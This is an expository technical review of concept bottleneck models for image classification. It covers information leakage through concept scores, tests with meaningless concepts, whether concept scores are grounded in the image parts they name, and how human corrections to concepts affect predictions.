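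Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the label loss never affects the encoder. They trained an encoder to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to predict from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The second network was 69% accurate, although the true concepts were always 0 and should have allowed it to do no better than 50%.

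The probabilities were useful because they depend on how close an image lies to the encoder's boundary for a 4 or a 5. Images of different digits lie at different distances, even when all are on the "absent" side. The activations for "is a 4" had a −0.72 correlation with the main direction in which the images varied. A classifier given only an image's position along that direction told odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

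Mahinpei's team repeated the test with meaningless concepts. Each concept was defined by a random plane through the space of possible images, and was true for images on one side and false for images on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
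| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The yes-or-no values became more useful as their number grew, because a hundred random planes locate an image fairly well. The soft scores were even more useful because they also reflected the distance to each plane.

Leakage can also carry information about a concept that is missing from the list. In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent concepts were each true half the time, and the label was positive if at least two of them were true. Knowing only two of the concepts allows 75% accuracy, because they settle the label in the half of cases where they agree, and a guess is right in half of the rest. A CBM jointly trained on only two of the concepts was more than 90% accurate. Its AUC for the label was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of those two concepts.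 Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

The obvious remedy for leakage is to round the scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones. Havasi and colleagues, who proposed their hard model the same year, traced leakage to labels that the concepts do not fully determine, which is why removing it usually lowers accuracy. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, the concept list probably needs revising if soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones.

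Cagliyan and colleagues describe their caption bottleneck as free of leakage by construction, because its classifier sees only text and cannot influence the captions. This prevents the captions from being trained to carry a code that lowers the label loss, but they can still carry unintended information. For example, if a captioning model writes longer descriptions of one species than of another, the classifier can use caption length to tell them apart.

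### Predicting the concept and nothing else

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not require it to exclude other information. They point out that a unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

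For example, a logit of 5.017 could mean "red wing, species 17" and a logit of 5.142 could mean "red wing, species 142". Both correspond to a probability above 0.99, and their concept losses differ by less than 0.001. Even a linear label predictor can decode the species from the logit *z* by finding the nearest of the 200 species values μₖ. The nearest value is the one with the largest 2μₖ*z* − μₖ², which is linear in *z*. The concept loss doesn't rule out such a fine code, but a real model is unlikely to use one because the weights would have to be enormous.

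Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third loss that penalises each unit for differing from a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target logit is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The training objective becomes

label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − target for *c*ⱼ)²,

where β and γ set the strength of the two added terms. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. In logits, the red wing scores are 2.20 for A and 3.89 for B. The noise alone would reduce the accuracy of the best threshold from 100% to about 80%. The penalty then pulls both logits towards 3, and as the gap between them closes, the accuracy falls towards 50%.

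This penalty is meant to reduce *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information that a unit contains about the image *X* beyond its true concept. The standard is very strict, because even justified uncertainty violates it. If a wing is half hidden and the encoder outputs 0.6, the score shows that this photograph is harder to judge than one scored 0.99. If one species often perches with its wings hidden, the same uncertainty also helps to identify the species. A score can therefore leak information without any hidden code, by reflecting how clearly the concept is visible.

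### Measuring leakage in trained models

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these definitions into two scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)) / *H*(*Y*)).

The red wing score gets (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. The interconcept leakage (ICL) score is a similar measure for pairs of concepts. It is the mutual information between two predicted scores minus that between the two true concepts, with each term scaled by the entropies involved. A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

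An independent check on the leakage scores CTL and ICL is to give each model's label predictor the true concepts and compare its accuracy with that of a predictor trained on true concepts from the start. If the model's own predictor does worse, it must rely on information that the true concepts do not contain. On one set of computer-generated scenes, two CBMs both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When given the true concepts, the model trained with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the one trained with λ = 0.01 lost 67 points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the second model, so they showed a difference that the original accuracies did not.

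Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. On the CUB birds, the correlations were 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for the older measure. The Oracle Impurity Score was also well above zero for models with hard scores, which cannot leak in this way.

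CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread across many scores. A hundred scores could each contain very little information about the species and still identify it together, as the random planes did for digits. CTL also does not test what in the image a score is based on, so a foliage detector that predicts "curved beak" accurately in a skewed collection could have no measurable leakage.

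Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to find out what increases leakage. As expected, a weak concept loss increased it. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the model often failed to learn the task properly. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A linear label predictor also increased leakage, in seven of nine comparisons, when the true rule was not linear. No linear predictor can compute "exactly one of two concepts" from the true values, but an encoder can adjust the scores to make it possible:

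| Concepts present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| First only | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the label applies exactly when the sum is above 1.25. A designer who chooses a linear predictor for its readable weights may therefore get concept scores that are harder to interpret.

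Concept embedding models give the label predictor a vector for each concept. Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy in these models rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the label, but not with concept accuracy. Strengthening the concept loss, the usual remedy for leakage in a CBM, made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the others, which worsened inter-concept leakage. They conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

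### Roman law as a bottleneck for photographs

CBMs whose concept encoder and label predictor are single linear layers, *W*𝒸 and *W*𝒻, on a frozen backbone have a simpler problem. For a representation *h*, the logits are

*W*𝒻(*W*𝒸*h*) = (*W*𝒻*W*𝒸)*h* = *Wh*,

which is an ordinary linear probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. If there are at least as many independent concept scores as numbers in *h*, the label predictor can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the scores are called. This is the same change of basis that left the cuckoo logit at 5, except that each new number now has a name. In practice fewer scores may do. According to De Santis and colleagues, earlier studies found that about half as many concepts as numbers in the representation can be enough to preserve the accuracy of the original network.

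Tapli's team tested this with two absurd lists of concepts: 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". An image-text model scored how well each string or word matched each image, and the CBM learned to predict these scores. With either list, its accuracy on ImageNet100 was above 85%, not far below the 91.30% of a linear probe on the same ResNet-50. An explanation of why one of these models classified an image as a particular animal could consist of the words "fifth", "record" and "links".

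The proposed remedy, a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept encoder, makes accuracy depend on the concepts. On ImageNet100, replacing the list of relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. Results with irrelevant concepts also varied more between training runs.

But accuracy with meaningless concepts is still around 60%, whereas guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. One reason is that the logits are now *W*𝒻*W*₂ReLU(*W*₁*h*), where *W*𝒻*W*₂ is still a product of two linear layers. The label predictor can therefore act as a linear probe on the hidden layer inside the encoder. That layer learns only to predict the concept scores, so it may discard information they do not require, but it does not have to. Tapli and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to check their models for leakage.

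One proposed method tests a concept list before training. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts that an image-text model matches most strongly, converts the match scores to probabilities and calculates their entropy. An even spread would give 4.61 (using natural logarithms), and a lower value means that a few concepts stand out. For ImageNet100, the relevant list scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. The difference was much smaller for birds, where CUB's own attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The test could help to reject an unsuitable list, but it does not measure leakage in the finished model.

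### "Bird pizza"

A model that uses only a few concepts for each prediction is less able to rebuild the whole representation. De Santis and colleagues tested whether this makes the concept names matter. They replaced the concepts of several bird CBMs with random words, adding "bird" in front (as in "bird pizza") so that the labelling models would mark at least some photographs as positive.

The original version of VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted CNN with only about 1.5 contributing concepts per prediction, using either the real words or the random ones. It looks for each concept only in photographs of the species assigned to that concept, so the unit for "bird pizza" can become a cuckoo detector. Keeping the explanation short doesn't prevent this, because the single concept it lists can be the species under another name.

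When De Santis's team searched for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially with both real concepts and random words, though real concepts did slightly better when the model could use only a few. The difference was clearer in the team's own Mechanistic CBM, which was more accurate with real concepts when three to five concepts contributed, but about equally accurate with either when ten or more did.

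De Santis and colleagues average accuracy over six limits on the number of concepts. Five of those limits allow ten or more, and with that many, random words can classify birds about as accurately as meaningful concepts. The results at five concepts are therefore better evidence that a model benefits from what its concepts mean. But De Santis and colleagues report that even five random words give much higher accuracy than guessing, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without removing it.

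A random-word test measures how much accuracy a method can reach without meaningful concepts, so it is a useful baseline when someone cites a CBM's accuracy as evidence that its concepts are good. It does not show that a model with sensible concepts has learned them incorrectly.

### The case for some leakage

All of this work treats leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake whenever the concept list is incomplete. A list is complete if *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the label once all the true concepts are known. Few real lists are close to complete, because annotations are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. Lists written by language models have not solved this, since the CBMs that use them are still less accurate than unrestricted networks.

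In the red-wing example, a model without leakage can only guess between A and B if "red wing" is its only concept. A model that does better must be using information that the concept does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks how to control this information so that the named concepts still work as intended.

The proposed answer is "benign leakage". It divides the representation of each concept into a part *C̄*ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder *R*ᵢ, which does not. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

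sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), and

localization: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ),

where *R* is all the remainders together and the subscript −*i* means all the other concepts. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain everything about the label that the true concepts leave out. Localization requires the correctable part of a concept to be as informative about the label as the true concept would be.

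The original red wing model fails the sufficiency condition. It stores the species in the same number as the wing colour, so correcting that number to 1 destroys the extra information. Moving the species information to a separate, unnamed unit fixes this. Suppose the model also has a "curved beak" concept, which does help to identify the species. If the unnamed unit already reveals the species, the beak score adds nothing, and the model fails the localization condition. The model can meet both conditions only if the unnamed unit supplies the information that the named concepts lack and doesn't repeat what they provide.

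To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the second label loss from the hybrid bird model, computed with every concept corrected. The lowest value that this full-correction loss can reach is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections change only the concept parts and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use the remainders fully. Independent training is an extreme case in which the label predictor learns from corrected concepts alone.

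The loss does not enforce localization, because a remainder that encoded the species would satisfy sufficiency perfectly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training tends to find simple solutions, and that when the true concepts are supplied anyway, using them is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

One experiment trained a standard network with no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values to compute the full-correction loss. Without this overwriting, those units predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%, although they had not been directly trained to do so. This is good evidence that the full-correction loss encourages a network to store concepts in the intended units. It does not show that the concepts are absent from other units, which localization also requires.

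The table compares the hybrid bird model with the independent CBM, which has the same 22 named concepts but none of the 500 unnamed units.

| | Hybrid with full-correction loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid is far more accurate than the independent model and predicts the named concepts almost as well. For each species, the two models share an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call the independent model interpretable and the hybrid uninterpretable if they look so similar by the field's own measures.

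### What the similar scores can show

Concept ROC-AUC is a poor test for leakage because it depends only on whether photographs with the concept score higher than photographs without it. If every bird without red wings scores below 0.90, the red wing scores have a perfect ROC-AUC and still leak a full bit. In the hybrid, much of the extra information can also be in the 500 unnamed units, which this measure doesn't cover. The result shows that adding these units did little harm to the accuracy of the named scores.

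The shared weights are stronger evidence. Five units chosen at random from all 522 would have an average of 0.05 units in common with the independent model's top five, and five chosen from the 22 named concepts would have 1.1. The similarity also held for lists longer than five. But the unnamed units can still dominate the prediction. If five named concepts each contributed 2 to a logit and 500 unnamed units each contributed 0.1, the named concepts would supply only 10 of the total of 60.

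The accuracies give a rough idea of how much the unnamed units matter. The hybrid is 25.7 percentage points more accurate than the independent model, so there must be at least 25.7% of the test photographs on which the hybrid is right and the independent model is wrong. Debot and Marra's test would be more direct, because it measures how often predictions change without the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics who call leaky models less interpretable rarely define interpretability, which makes the claim impossible to test. Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if the levels of its meaningful concepts uniquely determine its output. Under this definition, two photographs with the same named scores should get the same prediction, which can be tested. A strict bottleneck always passes this test, but the hybrid can fail because its unnamed units may differ between the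 two photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the correct answer. Twenty-two concepts may not be enough to explain why a bird is a cuckoo, but in a strict bottleneck they fully explain why the model predicted one, even when it is wrong. In the hybrid, the concepts explain the predictions less fully, but the predictions are right much more often. This is probably a good trade for someone who mainly wants the species name.

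*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It accepts task leakage as useful when the concepts are insufficient and the leakage is well controlled, but considers inter-concept leakage always undesirable. This fits the red wing example. Putting the missing species information in a separate unit does not change the meaning of "red wing", but a wing score that also reflects the beak no longer measures only whether the wing is red.

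Accuracy gained through leakage is harder to accept when someone has to check the decision. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. A leaky model might encode signs of spread in its concept scores and recommend the right treatment more often, but the doctor would see only the tumour grade and similar findings, and could not check the evidence behind the recommendation. A strict model would make more mistakes, but the doctor could see that its recommendation ignored whether the cancer had spread.

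## Does a concept score come from the part of the image it names?

A concept score can be free of leakage without depending on the part of the image it names. In the standard version of the CUB bird photographs, every black-billed cuckoo has the label "curved beak". An encoder that recognises cuckoos by their tails could therefore output a perfect "curved beak" score for every cuckoo, even one with its beak hidden behind a leaf. If it did the same for the other 199 species, it would have perfect concept accuracy and no leakage. But its scores would lack grounding, meaning that they would not depend on the visual evidence a person would use for each concept.

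Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, accept that a model can predict a concept accurately from parts of the image other than the one it names, but they argue that the concept is then no longer a trustworthy explanation. Similarly, a birder who sees only a cuckoo's tail can correctly infer what the beak looks like, but would not give the beak as the reason for calling the bird a cuckoo.

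### Heatmaps for concept scores

A saliency map computed from the concept unit instead of the species logit can show which pixels affect a concept score. This post-hoc explanation is needed because a CBM's concept encoder is as hard to interpret as a standard CNN, even though a CBM is supposed to make such explanations unnecessary.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, published the first evidence that a concept score may not come from the part of the image it names. They applied three gradient-based saliency methods to bird CBMs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and for "leg color" none of the methods highlighted the leg. Joint and independent training gave the same result.

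In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between the pixel most relevant to a concept's score and the part the concept names. They found that pixel with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. The average distance was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide, although the model got 96.85% of the concept labels right. The bird's eyes often had high relevance, whatever the concept. With integrated gradients, the distance was about a third greater for most parts, so the result depends partly on the attribution method.

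These maps are weak evidence on their own. Integrated gradients can trace a bird's outline even when much of the network has random weights, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept scores.

In an experiment that did not rely on heatmaps, they trained knee CBMs with only one of the ten x-ray findings in the bottleneck. Depending on the finding, the jointly trained models predicted the grade with an error (RMSE) of 0.44 to 0.50, while predictors given the finding's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. A score for a single finding could hardly predict the grade so well unless it also reflected other signs of arthritis in the x-ray. Sequentially trained models, whose encoders never learn from the grade, had errors of 0.56 to 0.76.

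### Covering up the named part

A more direct test is to remove the named part and see whether the score falls. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the head from one image of a bird, and the predicted probability of "gray forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

For a larger comparison, they used heatmaps again. They cropped each photograph to the bird, found the peak of a Grad-CAM++ map for each concept, and drew a square 90 pixels wide around it. Their trustworthiness score is the percentage of cases in which the square contains the named part. Ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7 and 26.2 on eight backbones. If the images were the usual 224 pixels wide, a square around a random point would contain a given part at most 16% of the time. The three transformers, which all scored below 14, would then have done no better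 than chance. Some of the low scores may be due to errors in the heatmaps.

Raman and colleagues instead blacked out the named part and, separately, parts that belong to other concepts. A grounded score should change a lot when the named part is hidden and very little when the other parts are. The table shows the average change in the concept probability.

| | Named part covered | Other part covered |
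|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Simple shapes, ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes, concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For birds, covering one part rather than another made almost no difference to the concept score. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail blacked out, probably from the body or head.

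In the simple images, every position holds either a square or a triangle, and the shape in one position gives no clue to the others. On these images, the ordinary CBM's score for each concept depended mostly on the shape that the concept names. The model did much worse in a test that searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside that shape. Such changes could shift its scores by 1.000, the largest amount possible, and deeper networks were generally more susceptible to them. This is a worst case that may never occur in ordinary photographs.

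Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, partly because these models had a lower worst case, at 0.724. The masking results cast doubt on that advice, since the models barely distinguished the named shape from the others.

CBMs with machine-made labels have the same problem. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, blacked out a box around the named part of each bird. On average, Label-free CBM's scores kept 87% of their value and VLG-CBM's kept 90%. VLG-CBM's scores depended little on the named part even though its labels come from an object detector that finds that part.

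### Labels that do not match the photograph

A model can hardly learn to look at the tail if the tail is hidden in many of the photographs labelled "striped tail". In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels used for training with the crowdworkers' original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. When they kept only the annotations that crowdworkers were most certain about, roughly 55% of the total, agreement rose only to about 84%.

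A species label may differ from a crowdworker's label for a particular photograph because the part is out of view. Majority voting also gives every bird of a species the same labels, even though male and female mallards, for example, look different. Other disagreements came from crowdworkers' mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when the photograph showed only its head. In about 64% of the disagreements, the crowdworker had marked a concept as present and the species label marked it as absent.

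CBMs match the species-level labels on about 95% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get so far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are crowdworkers' errors, and in those cases a model that identified the attribute correctly from the image would agree with the species label. But if a bird's leg is hidden, a model can't get its colour from the photograph.

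The per-image annotations are also poor predictors of species. The best classifier using only these annotations reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with over 70% for typical CBMs. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and an image can show differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The rest of the audit examines where the extra accuracy comes from.

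### Information that bypasses the scores

Some of a model's accuracy may come from information that bypasses the named concept scores. To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's. For concept embedding models, they also trained a probe on the concept vectors.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on vectors |
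|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Embedding model, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Embedding model, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

The embedding model is more accurate than its concept scores alone allow, by 7.2 points with species-level labels and 15.3 points with per-image labels. Probes on the vectors recover most or all of the difference, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores. An ordinary CBM has no second path to the label, so its smaller gap probably comes from differences in how the probe and the CBM's own label predictor learned.

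Bypassing explains only part of the extra accuracy, since the species can be predicted correctly from the CBM's scores alone 69.0% of the time. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 lowers this only to 68.5%. With species-level labels, a correct list of 112 zeros and ones is enough to identify the species, so rounded scores can carry nearly as much information about it as unrounded ones.

### Limiting how much of the bird each score can use

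To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each score could use. They used BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces most of its three-by-three kernels with one-by-one kernels. A one-by-one kernel does not enlarge the receptive field, so each position in the last layer depends on a patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The photographs, cropped around the bird, are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image.

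At each position (*u*, *v*), the model computes a separate feature vector *z*ᵢ for every concept *i* and compares it with a learned vector *p*ᵢ. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

*s*ᵢ = max over (*u*, *v*) of cos(*z*ᵢ(*u*, *v*), *p*ᵢ).

Every score therefore comes from one patch, and researchers can find that patch without a saliency map. The models in the table learned only from species-level concept labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen scores.

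| Patch behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores predict the species about as well as the crowdworkers' annotations do. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from outside a local patch. This is probably right, but part of the drop occurs because a nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing, so the scores also lose information about the concepts themselves.

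Adding a species loss to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Joint training can therefore put species information into the scores even when each score depends on a small patch of the image.

A concept score may also come from the length of the representation vector. In an ordinary CBM, a concept logit is a dot product, so doubling the length of the representation doubles every logit. In one such model, the lengths of the vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and the angles between the vectors accounted for 0.3%. When Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

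They describe these results as evidence about mechanisms, not an exact breakdown of CBM accuracy, because they did not test every combination. For example, they tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches, and every model in the table ignores vector length. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet may also change more than the patch size.

### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

A concept score can come from a small patch of the image that is not on the part the concept names. Saralajew and colleagues used the part positions that come with CUB to check whether the patch behind each score lay within about 34 pixels of the named part. They counted only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

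| Named part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good indicator of the species, and the species determines every label, so a patch of the head can predict the tail colour better than the tail itself. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because the tail label changes when the tail looks different or is out of view.

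Even then, the model found few of the tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The chosen patch was closer to the right part than to the other one in 56.9% of cases with per-image labels and 51.9% with species-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

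### Blurring the evidence

The last test in the audit also works for models without local patches. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the concept embedding model, it fell by only 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores alone would have done little to explain why.

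When the part named by a concept was blurred, the 33-pixel model's scores fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. But they fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head and by only 0.135 for the rest, which fits the finding that scores for concepts about other parts often depend on the head.

The two models' drops are not directly comparable because the 33-pixel model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the embedding model's from 0 to 1. The models also have different backbones, and the researchers cropped the photographs differently. In addition, a probability near 1 can change little when its logit changes a lot. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96, for example, lowers the logit from 4.6 to 3.2. Comparing the drop from blurring the named part with the drop from blurring an unrelated part is more reliable because both drops are on the same scale. This comparison shows that the embedding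 model's scores hardly depended on which part was blurred.

### Better labels

The audit covers only CUB, so it can't show whether CBMs would do better with cleaner data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this with computer-generated images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the type of poker hand. When the cards appeared in many different combinations, CBMs typically placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for each concept on the correct card. A standard network with the same layers placed about 30% to 40% there.

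They then gave each type of hand a fixed set of cards. The two and four of hearts now always appeared together, so a model could predict "two of hearts" perfectly by looking at the four. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the relevance was on the wrong cards. The four of clubs was an exception because it appeared in two types of hand with different cards, so no other card reliably predicted it.

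If concepts always occur together, accurate labels are therefore not enough to make each score come from the part of the image it names. Raman and colleagues also found that training on a wider range of concept combinations made the scores more consistent when other concepts in the image changed.

The results on chest x-rays were weaker. Even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Per-image labels helped for some findings, but labels shared by a whole class did better for others. The example maps add little evidence because they came from Guided Grad-CAM, which can produce much the same maps for a random network.

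Per-image labels require someone to annotate every image, and CUB's existing per-image annotations are noisy. In the audit, training on them instead of species-level labels lowered the CBM's species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. Part of this loss may come from grounding itself, because when a model stops inferring hidden parts from the species, its concept scores carry less information about the species.

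### Part prototypes

Another remedy is to change the model. Huang and colleagues built a CBM with 2,000 prototypes, which are learned vectors meant to represent parts such as a black forehead. The model compares each prototype with every position in the last feature map, keeps the best match, then predicts the concepts from these matches. Extra losses encourage the model to use the same place for concepts about the same part, so training requires a list of the concepts that belong together.

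This raised the trustworthiness score to between 42.4 and 70.5, and species accuracy was slightly higher than for ordinary CBMs on all eight backbones. However, the new model's trustworthiness scores come from its own prototype maps and the older models' scores come from Grad-CAM++, so they are not fully comparable. A position in a late feature map can also depend on distant parts of the image. When Huang and colleagues blacked out the named parts, the model's concept accuracy fell markedly, which is more convincing evidence that its concept scores depend on those parts.

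Jeon and colleagues use prototypes without human concept labels. CLIP scores how well each image patch matches each concept, and a loss trains the model to base each concept score on the matching patches. On birds, the model's accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.5% for VLG-CBM. Its concept scores kept 79% of their value when the named part was missing, so the improvement in localisation was modest. The model also inherits CLIP's biases, and CLIP is not designed to recognise fine details.

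*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a CBM whose prototypes people can see. A segmentation model first cuts the image into parts. For each part, the CBM selects the most similar prototype, which has a picture and a list of concepts, and gives the part those concepts. "Red" then means "looks like one of the pictures labelled red". A person can read the whole table of pictures and concepts, whereas a saliency map explains only one prediction. The model masks the rest of the image when it examines a part, so pixels outside the part cannot affect its concepts.

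A deep network still determines which pictures count as similar, and the method needs a segmentation model as well as concept labels. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the version for CUB has no segmentation model and treats the whole photograph as one part. A prototype for "curved beak" is therefore a picture of an entire bird, and readers cannot tell from the table whether the model compared the beaks.

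## What happens when someone corrects a concept?

A radiologist may notice that a CBM has scored an artefact in an x-ray as a bone spur. The radiologist can lower the bone spur score and recompute the grade without knowing which pixels caused the mistake. Researchers call this an intervention. Correct interventions usually make the model's final prediction more accurate, but the gain depends on how the model was trained, and in some models correcting a single score makes the prediction worse.

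### Replacing a score

When the label predictor takes probabilities, a correction sets a yes-or-no concept to 0 or 1. When it takes logits, Koh and colleagues set the concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training logits, which keeps the corrected value within the range the label predictor was trained on. For example, if 5% of the "curved beak" logits are above 3, a birder who reports a curved beak sets the logit to 3, which is a probability of 0.95. Marcou and colleagues used nearly the same rule in 2026, with percentiles of the probabilities.

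The rule can fail for rare concepts. Some attributes in the bird list occur in as few as ten of the 200 species, so only about 5% of the photographs are labelled with them. Even with a perfect encoder, the 95th percentile of such a concept's logits is near the border between "absent" and "present", so correcting the concept to "present" may have little effect.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the choice of which concept to correct (the policy) from the choice of its new value (the strategy). In its experiments, the strategy that gave the most accurate labels was often not the one that gave the most accurate concepts.

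Correcting a concept changes a number inside the model but does not change the knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis, but correcting the model's swelling score could still make its predicted grade more accurate. Similarly, if lowering the score for a narrowed joint changes the predicted grade from severe to mild, this explains the model's prediction but does not show what would happen if a surgeon widened the joint.

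### Corrections taken from the dataset

Koh and colleagues used a program, rather than radiologists or birders, to make the corrections. It looked up the true concept values in the dataset's annotations. For the knees, it corrected the findings in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting just two of the ten findings cut the error (RMSE) in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

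Without corrections, the independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others, but it was the most accurate once all ten findings were corrected. Its label predictor had learned from annotations instead of the encoder's predictions, which is consistent with this result.

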